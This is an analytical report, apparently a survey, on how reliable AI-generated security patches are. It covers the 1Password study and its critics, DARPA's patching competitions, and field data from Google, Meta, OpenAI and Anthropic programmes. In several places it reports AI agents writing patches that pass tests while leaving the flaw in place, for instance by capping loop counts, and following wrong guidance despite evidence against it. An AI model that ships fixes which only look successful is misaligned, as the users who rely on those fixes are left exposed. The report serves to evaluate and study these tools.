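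| Closed the hole and kept the program's behaviour (a clean fix) | 26.0% |
| Closed the hole but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the hole open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some patches in the second group rejected valid input along with malicious input, and others changed how the program read expressions. Someone whose server is under attack might gladly install a patch like that. For that person, the relevant success rate is closer to 46 per cent than to 26.

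### Fragile fixes and the Spring AI example

More than a third of the patches that closed a vulnerability were fragile because they left the dangerous code in place. In Spring AI, that code was an evaluator for a small expression language that can call Java code as well as compare values.

As a simplified example, suppose an application searches documents by author, and when a user types Kim, it evaluates the expression author == 'Kim'. An attacker can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then a call that runs a command on the server. Both models often tried to fix the real bug by escaping selected characters, which makes the evaluator treat them as ordinary text. The correct fix was to switch to a restricted evaluator that cannot make such calls.

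| Attacker's input | Unpatched | Quotation marks escaped | Restricted evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quotation mark, then a command | command runs | blocked | blocked |
| A command in a field that the program doesn't put in quotation marks | command runs | command runs | blocked |

A PoC that used only the first input would pass both patches. The graders could still count a fragile patch as a clean fix if they knew of no other route to the dangerous code. 1Password's research unit, *Off-by-1 Labs*, says on its page that 17 per cent of the patches were robust, roughly what remains of the 26 per cent after removing a third as fragile.

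### What the prompts changed

According to 1Password, 31 per cent of patches were clean fixes when the prompt contained only correct guidance, and 15 per cent were when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the fix. The 15 per cent figure may be a mistake. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* and security blogger Davi Ottenheimer's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) both give 15.2 per cent as the share of patches that fixed the vulnerability, cleanly or not, under wrong guidance. Yamashita (2026), writing in Japanese for the news site ITmedia, reports a clean-fix rate of 7.4 per cent for prompts with a plausible but wrong fix.

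| Guidance about the fix | Closed the hole | Clean fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

In each row, about half of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were clean, which suggests that 7.4 per cent is the figure to compare with 31 per cent. But 1Password's 15 per cent may instead cover a wider set of misleading prompts.

The agents often followed wrong advice even when they had found evidence against it while working. This matters for unattended repair because the bug reports that guide it will sometimes contain a wrong diagnosis. More detailed prompts raised the rate at which agents fixed the original vulnerability from 51.8 to 76.3 per cent, but eSecurity Planet reports that the prompts did little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

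### Trail of Bits' objections to the tasks and prompts

In September, Trail of Bits (2026) called the 26 per cent figure misleading. Two of the nine prompts, accounting for 22 per cent of the data, included an instruction to apply a wrong fix. One of the three modes, accounting for 36 per cent of the data, didn't allow the agent to build or run the code. Both models ran at their default reasoning settings, and the study didn't test whether higher settings would have helped.

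The first objection is fair, but it explains little of the gap between 26 and 86 per cent. Even if every patch written under the wrong-fix prompts had failed, the clean-fix rate for the rest would be 33 per cent (26 divided by 0.78).

The choice of bugs probably matters more. The clean-fix rate ranged from 3 per cent for one vulnerability to 60 per cent for another. Thousands of attempts give a precise rate for these bugs, but the study covers only six. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the average at about nine percentage points. If the bugs had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 49 per cent, but the researchers chose bugs that needed complex fixes. News coverage often left this out, as in CyberScoop's headline *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*.

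### Why 26 and 86 per cent measure different things

Trail of Bits got 86 per cent by counting only the trials in which agents could run code and were not told to apply a wrong fix. In those trials, 2,634 of 3,067 patches blocked the exploit that the study supplied.

| | 26% | 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Patches counted | all 6,080 | 3,067 written under better conditions |
| What a patch had to do | close the hole completely and preserve other behaviour | block the supplied exploit |
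| How success was judged | grades from two models | recorded test results |

Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit does not prove the repair is complete. Wheeler calls the figure "far too generous" for that reason in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. The figure counts patches judged plausible by the PoC alone.

If the grades are right, the published numbers also suggest that probably between 36 and 60 per cent of those plausible patches were clean. The upper figure assumes that all of the study's roughly 1,580 clean fixes were among the 2,634 patches that blocked the exploit under better conditions. The lower figure assumes that being able to run code made no difference. The clean-fix rate without the wrong-fix prompts was about 31 per cent, which would make about 36 per cent of the exploit-blocking patches clean.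 For comparison, 61 per cent of the Codex patches that stopped the PoC on PatchBench passed every check.

Trail of Bits also objects that agents with a PoC were told to stop once their patch defeated it, while the graders looked for other ways to reach the bug. This makes the study a poor test of what the models could do if told to search more widely. But the result is relevant to unattended systems that accept any patch that stops the PoC, because they apply the same stopping rule.

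### Errors by the graders

The researchers compared a sample of the automatic grades with their own judgments. The two agreed on which of five outcomes applied in 65.9 per cent of cases. They agreed 87.7 per cent of the time on whether the patch had fixed the original bug, but only 70.5 per cent of the time on whether it had introduced a new one. The two models gave different outcomes to 36.8 per cent of the patches. The finding that about half the patches left the vulnerability in place is therefore more reliable than the exact split between clean fixes and other outcomes.

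Some errors made the agents look worse than they were. For ActiveMQ, Trail of Bits found that 8 per cent of the grades penalised a change in behaviour that the fix was supposed to make.

Other errors made the AI patches look better. The kernel developers' first fix for Copy Fail, the Linux vulnerability, contained an off-by-one error, in which a program counts one too many or one too few. The developers corrected it in their next change, but the graders had only the first fix to compare against, so they caught the error in 24 of the 248 AI patches that repeated it. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of all patches that introduced a vulnerability from 4.5 to about 8 per cent.

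The Chrome bug was a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. According to Ottenheimer, about 40 per cent of the patches with the right overall design only moved the bug into a callback, a function stored to run later. The graders passed many of these patches as clean.

The researchers found the Copy Fail and Chrome errors themselves and described them in the paper, but did not correct the headline rates. Ottenheimer accuses them of knowingly publishing false figures, but these two errors mean that the agents did worse than reported. Neither he nor Trail of Bits gives a corrected clean-fix rate, and the errors they identify do not show that it would be much above 26 per cent.

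### The missing human baseline

Ottenheimer's other main objection is that the study did not measure how often human programmers would have fixed the same bugs correctly. He points to two faulty human fixes discussed in the paper: the first fix for Copy Fail and a fix for freenginx, a web server that the paper covers in a separate case study.

Freenginx can run small programs written in the language Perl. Its bug allowed Perl to destroy a callback before the server had used it. An agent directed by a Trail of Bits engineer wrote a patch that prevented this on two of the three vulnerable code paths but missed the third. The project's maintainer closed that submission and wrote a separate fix that covered all three.

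Both fixes introduced the same new crash. If a request timed out, the server made it unusable and then released the callback. Releasing the callback could run Perl code that still tried to use the request, which crashed the server process. To find this, a tester would have had to check what happened when a request ended early, which was not part of the original bug. Trail of Bits accepts the paper's criticism of its patch and argues that the maintainer's identical mistake shows why agents need to be compared with humans.

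That comparison would be useful, but two faulty fixes are not enough to establish a human error rate. The study also used the official human fixes as the standard for the five vulnerabilities other than Copy Fail, and neither critic reports a defect in those. Trail of Bits has broader evidence from its consulting work, where one in eight of the developers' first fixes failed, but those fixes were not for these six bugs.

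### Research standards and 1Password's revision

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticised the 1Password study's scholarship. The study claimed there was "very little prior work" and cited 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, while the PatchBench paper cited 73. It also omitted AutoPatchBench, an earlier benchmark from Meta, and used the term "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry. Hussain asked for a correction or retraction. These faults are a reason to check the study carefully, but they don't show which way its main result might be wrong.

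1Password published a revision of the paper on 26 October. The new title limits the claim to "complex, novel vulnerabilities", but the headline rates are unchanged. 1Password defends the design as a model of constraints that developers might face, including default settings, limited budgets and wrong information. It concedes that these constraints may have held the agents back, and says it would be useful to study next whether stronger verification would change the results. It has released its software and all 6,480 patches, including the excluded ones.

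The revised post also states that the researchers had expected a success rate above 67 per cent. The results contradict that prediction but support the hypothesis in the original paper, that the models would fail to fix the bug or introduce a new one more than 30 per cent of the time. Hoodlet, one of the three original authors, did not write the revision.

### Who had an interest in the result

1Password sells security products and used the study to launch its research unit, whose web page shows the failure rates alongside product demonstrations. Trail of Bits was defending its own work, because the faulty freenginx patch came from Patch the Planet, its joint project with OpenAI. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) credits that partnership for the project's early results. OpenAI also made one of the two models in the study.

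According to Hussain, the 1Password paper's three authors had all come to the company from Trail of Bits, where she had also worked. Ottenheimer, who had already criticised 1Password over unrelated matters, announced that he would file a complaint about the study.

When 1Password asked Anthropic, which made the other model, for its response, the company recommended testing patches by running them instead of only inspecting the code, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now. Anthropic made this recommendation even though it had a commercial reason to play down the need for human review.

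## Exercises and competitions in which machines patched without human review

Since 2008, the US military's research agency, DARPA, has sponsored three tests in which programs installed or submitted security patches without human approval. The first was an exercise with ClearView, and the other two were competitions with cash prizes and published scoring rules that specified the penalty for a bad patch.

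### ClearView on a running browser

*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, a system that patched running programs without needing their source code. ClearView learned conditions, called invariants, that held during normal use, and its patches enforced them. The invariants concerned the values that individual instructions handled. For example, a length might never fall below 1, or a function call might only ever go to one of three places.

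Separate monitors checked for jumps to code the program should not run and for writes outside a block of memory, and stopped the program if they detected either. This blocked the attack but also left the user unable to use the program, so the patch was meant to keep the program running through the next attack.

1. After the first attack, ClearView added checks on the invariants near the point of failure.
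2. During the next two attacks, it recorded which invariants broke just before the failure.
3. It generated patches that forced those invariants to hold, by resetting a value, skipping a function call or returning early.
4. It installed the most promising patch and kept it if the program ran for ten seconds without failing. If the program failed later, ClearView looked for a better patch.

One attack made the Firefox browser calculate a negative length for a piece of text. The copying routine read this as a huge positive number and overwrote memory. In normal use the length had always been at least 1, so ClearView's patch set it to 1.

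In February 2008, eleven engineers from the security company Sparta attacked Firefox with ten exploits, after months of access to ClearView's source code.

| Result | Exploits, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The monitors blocked the attack | 10 |
| ClearView found a working patch during the exercise | 7 |
| It found one only after its developers changed the set-up | 2 |
| It never found one | 1 |

The nine successes that Qi and colleagues later examined include two from after the exercise. ClearView took 4.9 minutes on average to produce a working patch. The attackers could not find a harmless web page that the patched browser handled differently from the unpatched one, or get ClearView to keep a harmful patch.

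For four of the exploits, including the one it never patched successfully, the first patch ClearView tried did not work. The monitors kept blocking the attack while it tried others, so a bad patch led to a crash instead of a break-in. Its patches also changed the program's behaviour only when an invariant broke. An ordinary source-code patch has neither safeguard. But the protection tripled the time Firefox took to load a set of pages. The developers had also trained ClearView on parts of the browser related to known vulnerabilities, which probably helped it.

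### The Cyber Grand Challenge and the price of downtime

In the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, seven autonomous systems defended copies of the same network services and attacked each other's. Each service was a compiled program with a planted vulnerability, and a system could replace its copy with a patched one. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring. In each of 96 rounds, a team's score for a service was

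availability × security × evaluation.

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a replacement failed functional tests or used over 5 per cent more resources, such as time or memory, than the original. The security score was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the team broke into.

With evaluation at 1, a fully working service that a rival broke into earned 1 × 1 = 1 point, and a secure service with availability of 0.5 earned 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. So a patch that halved availability gained nothing, even if it stopped every attack. Installing any patch also lost the team a full round of availability, which the organisers intended to represent the cost of downtime.

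The table assumes that a service stays in play for ten rounds, that every patch is perfect, and that a rival who can break in does so from the first round onwards. The last column uses the break-in rate from the final, where rivals broke into 20 of the 82 services, or 24 per cent.

| Policy | Points if no rival can break in | Points if a rival can | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never patch | 20 | 10 | 17.6 |
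| Patch at once | 18 | 18 | 18.0 |
| Patch after the first break-in | 20 | 17 | 19.3 |

Price and colleagues likewise conclude that waiting for a successful attack before patching would have scored higher. This is because the scoring rule deducts one point for each round of a break-in and nothing once the patch is in. A real company, however, cannot undo a leak of customer records by patching afterward.

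Some teams delayed replacing services and avoided replacing the same service twice. One team generally patched only after a break-in and then left the replacement alone, even when the organisers' feedback showed that it had zero availability. At the last minute, its developers had removed the code for reacting to such feedback. Another team replaced all but three services, whether or not they had been attacked, and restored the vulnerable original if availability dropped. Sometimes availability dropped because an unrelated service had slowed the whole machine, so the system discarded a good patch.

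At least two teams badly slowed their own services with flawed replacements. Price and colleagues found no case of a rival exploiting a hole that a patch had accidentally opened. This is only mildly reassuring, because rivals exploited fewer than a quarter of the services, though all of them had planted holes.

The teams also found a way round the availability rule. The organisers had padded the programs with useless data and calculations, because the programs were so small that any addition looked large. Teams could remove the padding to offset the overhead of general defences that hid the flaw instead of correcting it.

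### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) moved to real open-source projects in C and Java and gave the teams access to commercial language models. Its final ran for about 143 hours, with results released in August 2025. Each of the seven systems had to find vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had planted, and submit both triggering inputs and patches. The teams could not touch their systems after deployment, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), and the organisers checked patches by hand only after the competition ended.

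Carney's presentation *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gives the official results. Together the teams found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities and patched 43 (61 per cent), in 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal they had patched 15 of 59. In the final they also found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted, and patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the 6 in C. In *SoK*, a later analysis of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 63 planted vulnerabilities and 25 real ones, of which the teams patched 12.

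The 61 per cent figure combines the best results of seven systems and excludes the wrong patches they submitted. Trail of Bits (2025) reports 19 successful patches from its own system, which came second.

### What a wrong patch cost a team

Under the official scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), a correct patch earned

6 × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)),

which is 6 points at the start of a challenge and 3 at the deadline. The patch had to pass functional tests and stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had found for that vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this requirement favoured patches that corrected the root cause over those that filtered out one input.

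The organisers then multiplied the team's score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. At 90 per cent accuracy a team lost 0.01 per cent of its points. At 50 per cent it lost 6 per cent, and at 20 per cent it lost 41 per cent.

Suppose a system has earned 2 points for an input that triggers a vulnerability and has a patch that may be wrong. If it submits the patch at once and the patch is correct, its score rises to 8. If the patch fixes nothing, r falls to one half and the score drops to 2 × 0.9375 = 1.875. The system risks 0.125 points to gain 6, so submitting raises its expected score if the patch has more than about a 2 per cent chance of being correct.

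Teams could also earn a bonus for stating which input a patch fixed, but lost points if they were wrong. With the bonus, a correct patch in this example scores 12 and an incorrect one about 0.8. The break-even chance rises to about 11 per cent, which is still far below the accuracy anyone would want from patches installed without human review.

A patch that built properly but failed the functional tests earned nothing and did not lower r. The guide justifies this on the grounds that developers normally revise a patch after seeing test results. That suits a project that tests patches before installing them, but the rule barely penalized breaking a program in ways the tests could detect.

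Zhang, Park and colleagues give each team's accuracy. The numbers of accurate patches below are calculated from their percentages.

| Team | Patches counted | Accurate | Points lost for inaccuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 (84%) | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 (79%) | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 63 | 20 (32%) | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 (23%) | 13.5 | 153.7 |
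| Shellphish | 11 | 11 (100%) | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 (75%) | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 (33%) | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Across all seven teams, 99 of 202 patches (49 per cent) were accurate. Theori and Fuzzing Brain lowered the rate by making bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute these bursts more to strategy than to weak repair. The later PatchBench record of Theori's system, RoboDuck, fits that explanation.

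Theori lost less than 0.4 points for each of its 43 wrong patches, even if they accounted for all the points it lost, and earned about 5.5 for each correct one. The lost points still moved it from second place to third, where the prize was $1.5 million smaller. Shellphish submitted no wrong patches and came fifth. Its system fuzzed each patch for five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting it, though technical faults also lowered its score.

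### Wrong patches that passed every automatic check

Zhang, Park and colleagues also tested two agents outside the competition, giving them the crashing input for each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 53 patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. Two experts read the patches and judged 20 (38 per cent) wrong. MultiRetrieval, a simple agent taken from Team Atlanta's system, produced 57 such patches, and the experts judged 26 (46 per cent) wrong.

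Some patches for infinite loops just capped the number of repetitions. A patch for an image library stopped the crash but made the library produce the wrong colours along edges. Another patch, for a library that unpacks archives, was supposed to check where links pointed but instead rewrote the links.

Shen and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that 16 to 38 per cent of the patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code that passed all automatic validation were semantically wrong. The two figures measure different things. The 38 per cent is Claude Code's rate after expert review. The 16 per cent is the 6 of Team Atlanta's 37 competition patches that did not count as accurate, and under the rules a patch could fail for other reasons, such as a crashing input that only a rival had found. Team Atlanta's system tested its patches before submitting them, so those six had probably passed its own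 checks, but not necessarily the organisers'. Many of the people who wrote the audit also belonged to Team Atlanta.

Team Atlanta repeated the test in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), using ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026. Each agent had up to three attempts per crash and saw the error output after each failed attempt. Reviewers checked all 630 results by hand.

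| Agent | Correctly patched, out of 63 | Correct share of patches that passed the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (earlier audit) | 33 | 62% |
| Weakest of the ten in 2026 | about 36 | about 60% |
| Best of the ten in 2026 | about 45 | about 80% |

The best agents had clearly improved. The gain in correct patches may be larger than it appears, because the earlier figure combines three runs and each 2026 agent had only one. But a user who installed the best agent's passing patches without reviewing them would still have installed a wrong one about a fifth of the time.

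The reviewers found 145 wrong patches that had passed the checks and sorted them by type, counting some under two types. The largest group, 55 patches, changed the program's normal behavior. In addition, 38 treated the symptom rather than the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak.

Some of the rest misjudged what an attacker controls. In a task based on the network analyser Wireshark, many agents kept using the length stated in a packet to decide how much memory to handle, although an attacker can set that length to any number. In a task based on the logging library Log4j, many restricted remote lookups to a list of approved protocols, when the correct fix was to switch the lookups off.

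Team Atlanta then had a model choose among patches from several agents without telling it which were correct. For nearly every group size from three to ten agents, the model's choices included more correct patches than any single agent produced, but groups larger than three were not reliably better. A correct patch may be easier to recognise beside a clumsy one, though this method cannot help when every candidate is wrong.

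### Planted bugs and absent users

Planting bugs kept the answers out of the models' training data, but it also made some tasks artificial. A few of the AIxCC vulnerabilities were back doors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, and an agent could fix them by deleting the marked code. Claude Code and MultiRetrieval each correctly patched about half of the planted bugs. The Cyber Grand Challenge was further from ordinary software. *ATLANTIS* (2025) says it used simplified binaries on "a contrived computer architecture".

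A vulnerability counted in AIxCC only if an input could crash the program through a test harness that the organisers supplied. Many real projects have no such harness, and many real vulnerabilities, such as a missing permission check, do not cause a crash. The accuracy figures do, however, come from an unusually demanding test, since few projects could check a patch against crashing inputs from seven rival systems.

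Nobody depended on the patched programs in either competition. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a team lost points when its service stopped working, but the outage interrupted no one's business, and a break-in exposed only dummy data. The AIxCC organisers tested each patch separately on the original code, so two patches that conflicted with each other could both earn points. They reviewed the patches manually after the contest, when the users of a real project would already have been running them.

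## Field records of machine-written fixes in real projects

Competition organisers can check every patch afterwards, because they planted most of the bugs and receive few patches. Checking is harder for companies that use repair tools on working software. They mostly publish how many patches developers merged, and seldom how many turned out to be wrong.

### Repairnator and SapFix

Repairnator, a research bot that started running in 2017, monitored the automatic builds of open-source Java projects. When a build failed its tests, the bot tried to reproduce the failure and ran repair tools such as Nopol on it. Monperrus, Urli and colleagues reported in 2018 that the bot had examined 11,523 test failures in its first run, reproduced 3,551 and found patches for 15. None of the 15 was good enough to use. Some came after a person had already fixed the bug, and others made the build pass by coincidence.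 In a second run, the researchers screened the patches and proposed the better ones under an invented human name, Luc Esape, and developers merged five of them.

In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, announced SapFix, a tool that writes fixes for the company's own apps. A testing tool called Sapienz found crashes, and SapFix tried to stop each one by undoing a recent change, filling in a template such as a check for a missing value, or making small edits to the code. By 2019 the company had used SapFix on six production systems. SapFix tested its own patches, but an engineer still had to approve them.

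### Repair agents inside Google and Meta

*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) describes Passerine, an agent that Google tried on bugs from its internal issue tracker, with 20 attempts at each bug. At least one attempt produced a plausible patch for 73 per cent of the bugs reported by automated tools and 25.6 per cent of those reported by people. The researchers read the patches and found at least one that matched the developers' fix in meaning for 43 per cent of the tool-reported bugs and 17.9 per cent of the human-reported ones.

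Among bugs with a plausible patch, 59 per cent of those reported by machines and 70 per cent of those reported by humans had a correct one. A system that installed the first plausible patch would probably do worse, because a bug counted towards these figures if just one of 20 attempts produced a correct patch.

Another Google agent, FlowAgent, suggests fixes to developers whose changes fail a test. For *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), three experienced developers judged its suggestions for 195 randomly selected failures from 37 teams. They agreed that 131 (67 per cent) were correct. The other 64 were wrong or not quite right. Few companies publish results from a random sample in which someone judged every suggestion. This sample covers ordinary test failures, not vulnerabilities.

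Meta's figure measures acceptance instead. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that an agent published nearly 1,600 patches over three months, after automatic validation and a second model had filtered out poor ones. Engineers accepted 25.5 per cent, or about 400. After each merge, Meta verified that the test now passed on the main branch and closed the task automatically. Meta engineers could pass over a correct patch for many reasons, so the two figures don't show that FlowAgent is two and a half times as accurate.

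### Security patches from GitHub and Google

GitHub's Copilot Autofix, generally available since August 2024, proposes fixes for alerts from the CodeQL code scanner. A developer can accept, edit or dismiss each one. At launch, GitHub reported that the median time to fix an alert on newly submitted code was 28 minutes with the tool and an hour and a half without it, but these figures don't show how many of the fixes worked. Code scanner alerts usually come without a proof-of-concept exploit, so the developer may have little besides the scanner to test the patch against, and a patch that only disguises the dangerous pattern could clear the alert.

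*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that writes patches and investigates flaws with a debugger, fuzzing, differential testing and logical solvers. Another model compares the original and changed code to look for regressions. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it to a project. In six months, 72 of CodeMender's fixes went into open-source projects. Google did not say how many patches the agent had written, or how many its researchers and the projects had rejected.

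In July 2026, Google began attaching CodeMender patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software. It does this only for memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects, and a project can opt out. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the functionality tests. Google engineers also review the patches, but only as "a temporary measure during this beta phase". Once they stop, a project's maintainers will be the only people reviewing the patches.

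Those three automatic checks let many wrong patches through in the benchmark by Le and colleagues. CodeMender's other tools may catch some of these errors, but Google has not published a rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reports that, in a version for Google Cloud customers, the agent runs exploits in a sandbox the customer controls and delivers its fixes for review.

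Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team uses several agents to fix security bugs. One agent writes several candidate fixes, a critic evaluates them and asks for revisions, and other agents write tests. A developer then reviews the fix. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Models now write candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities, but Google does not say how many of the 1,072 fixes used a model's code or how many it later had to correct. It may well have the second figure, because it monitors the release branch for new crashes and regressions.

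### Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet is the part of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for using its models in defensive security, that helps open-source projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers from Trail of Bits agree with a project's maintainers on what to look at, search for vulnerabilities with OpenAI's models, and manually review every security issue before reporting it. They then develop and test patches, and the maintainers decide which to use. The record therefore covers patches that models and security experts produced together, which can still be wrong, as the disputed freenginx fix showed.

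In the first week, the engineers submitted 64 pull requests (proposed changes that a project can merge or decline), and projects merged 37. Many were not security fixes; Trail of Bits lists new tests, automatic security scanning, a clearer confirmation message and some features that maintainers had wanted. At least one project, the Python networking library aiohttp, preferred to write its own patches, and its maintainers fixed all eight reported problems within hours.

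A later tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covers 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. The programme had patches for 679 of them; projects had merged 472, and the other 207 were still open. The tally therefore lists no patches as rejected or later reverted. Perhaps there were none, but with so many patches it seems more likely that the tally has no category for them. This makes the apparent merge rate of 70 per cent hard to interpret.

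### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Claude Mythos Preview and other models to find vulnerabilities. For open-source software, its published counts mainly measure how fast people can write fixes. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of patches for 97 (6 per cent), according to the project's dashboard (quoted in Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12 per cent (Anthropic, 2026). A vulnerability counts as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

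Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings by November and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real. But 3,225 of the reported vulnerabilities had gone to maintainers without that review, so some of the unpatched ones may be false alarms.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the low number of patches partly to overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked the company to slow its reports because they needed more time to design fixes. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the findings and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

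The counts are uncertain. About five months into the project, the dashboard showed 421 patched vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings listed only 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The ledger also had 245 withdrawn entries, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's figure for the share of findings that were real. But a withdrawal does not necessarily mean a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one (Anthropic, 2026, *About this dashboard*). In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after finding that many reports were duplicates.

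Elsewhere in Project Glasswing, many partner companies use Mythos Preview to write some of the patches for their own software, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The open-source dashboard does not cover that software.

### Why a merge rate is not a correctness rate

Let p be the share of proposed patches that are correct, a the chance that reviewers merge a correct patch, and b the chance that they merge a wrong one. The merge rate is

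pa + (1 − p)b,

and the share of merged patches that are correct is pa divided by that total. Two projects can have the same merge rate and very different patches.

| Out of 100 proposed patches | Strict project | Lenient project |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 40 |
| Correct and merged | 48 | 32 |
| Wrong and merged | 2 | 18 |
| Merge rate | 50% | 50% |
| Correct share of merged patches | 96% | 64% |

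Reviewers often reject agents' pull requests for reasons other than correctness. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that only 35.7 per cent of rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. For *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), researchers read 600 rejected pull requests. Automated builds or tests had failed on 99 of them, 19 were incorrect and 15 were incomplete. Others duplicated existing work or added features nobody wanted, and four violated licensing rules. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that maintainers had closed some bug fixes because another pull request had already solved the problem.

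Some rejections are justified. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reran rejected changes that were meant to make software faster and found that most of the claimed improvements did not appear.

Wrong patches can get merged because many agent pull requests receive little scrutiny. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 77.5 per cent of merged agent pull requests were merged by their submitter, compared with 57.6 per cent of human ones. In *Merged, Not Measured*, people running an agent merged 306 of its performance fixes themselves, 209 of them within an hour. Of those 209, 97 per cent had no written comment from a human.

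The choice of bugs and projects also affects the merge rate. OSS-Fuzz gives CodeMender reproducible memory errors, which makes a patch easier to test. Patch the Planet works with maintainers who have agreed to take part and helped decide what it should look for, so they are probably more receptive than maintainers who get an unexpected patch from a stranger.

### Reverts and follow-up fixes

A few studies have followed agents' changes after the merge. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked 4,505 merged agent pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days each. They looked for later fixes to at least one of the same files, then used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify whether each fix corrected a problem that the original change had introduced. A human reviewer checked a sample of the positive classifications and agreed with 90 per cent of them.

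By this measure, 4.5 per cent of the agent pull requests needed a fix within 30 days. To compare agent and human changes, the researchers used a shorter period that both groups shared, in which 3.7 per cent of agent changes and 2.3 per cent of human changes needed a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

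The true error rate could be much higher than 4.5 per cent, because the study counted only mistakes that someone noticed and fixed within a month. If 20 per cent of merged changes were wrong and developers corrected a quarter of those in time, the study would record 5 per cent. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6 per cent of the fixes, so some fixes may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the first mistake.

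*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) instead counted reverts, where developers undo a change entirely, among 26,283 merged pull requests over 90 days. The two studies rank the agents differently.

| Agent | Needed a verified fix within 30 days | Revert rate over 90 days, compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | about half |
| Cursor | 5.2% | no clear difference |
| Devin | 3.7% | about 1.3 times |
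| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | no clear difference |
| Claude Code | 3.2% (2 of 63) | no clear difference |

Codex had the most follow-up fixes but the lowest revert rate. This may be because its mistakes were small enough to correct without removing the whole change. The two studies also used different samples and time limits.

Xia and Miller, in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), followed code in 182 projects for a year to measure how long agents' code lasts before someone changes it. Developers replaced agents' lines at about the same rate as human-written lines, but the rate of changes that fixed defects was 49 per cent higher for the agents' code.

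Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, found that such results depend heavily on the method. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed developers changing Devin's code sooner than human code, but only 3 did once they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. On their data, the finding about defect fixes also depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. Code from agents that worked under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

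None of these studies was limited to security patches, and their methods would miss many of the worst failures. Users complain when a patch breaks a feature, and developers revert it, but when a patch leaves a vulnerability open, the program works normally until someone attacks it. The faulty patch can therefore stay in place for years and look like a success.

### Patching without a reviewer

No organisation appears to have published a record of installing AI-written vulnerability fixes in working software without human review. GitHub, Google and OpenAI all say that a person decides whether to use each patch. Google has said it intends to drop one layer of review for OSS-Fuzz, but the maintainers will still have to accept the patches.

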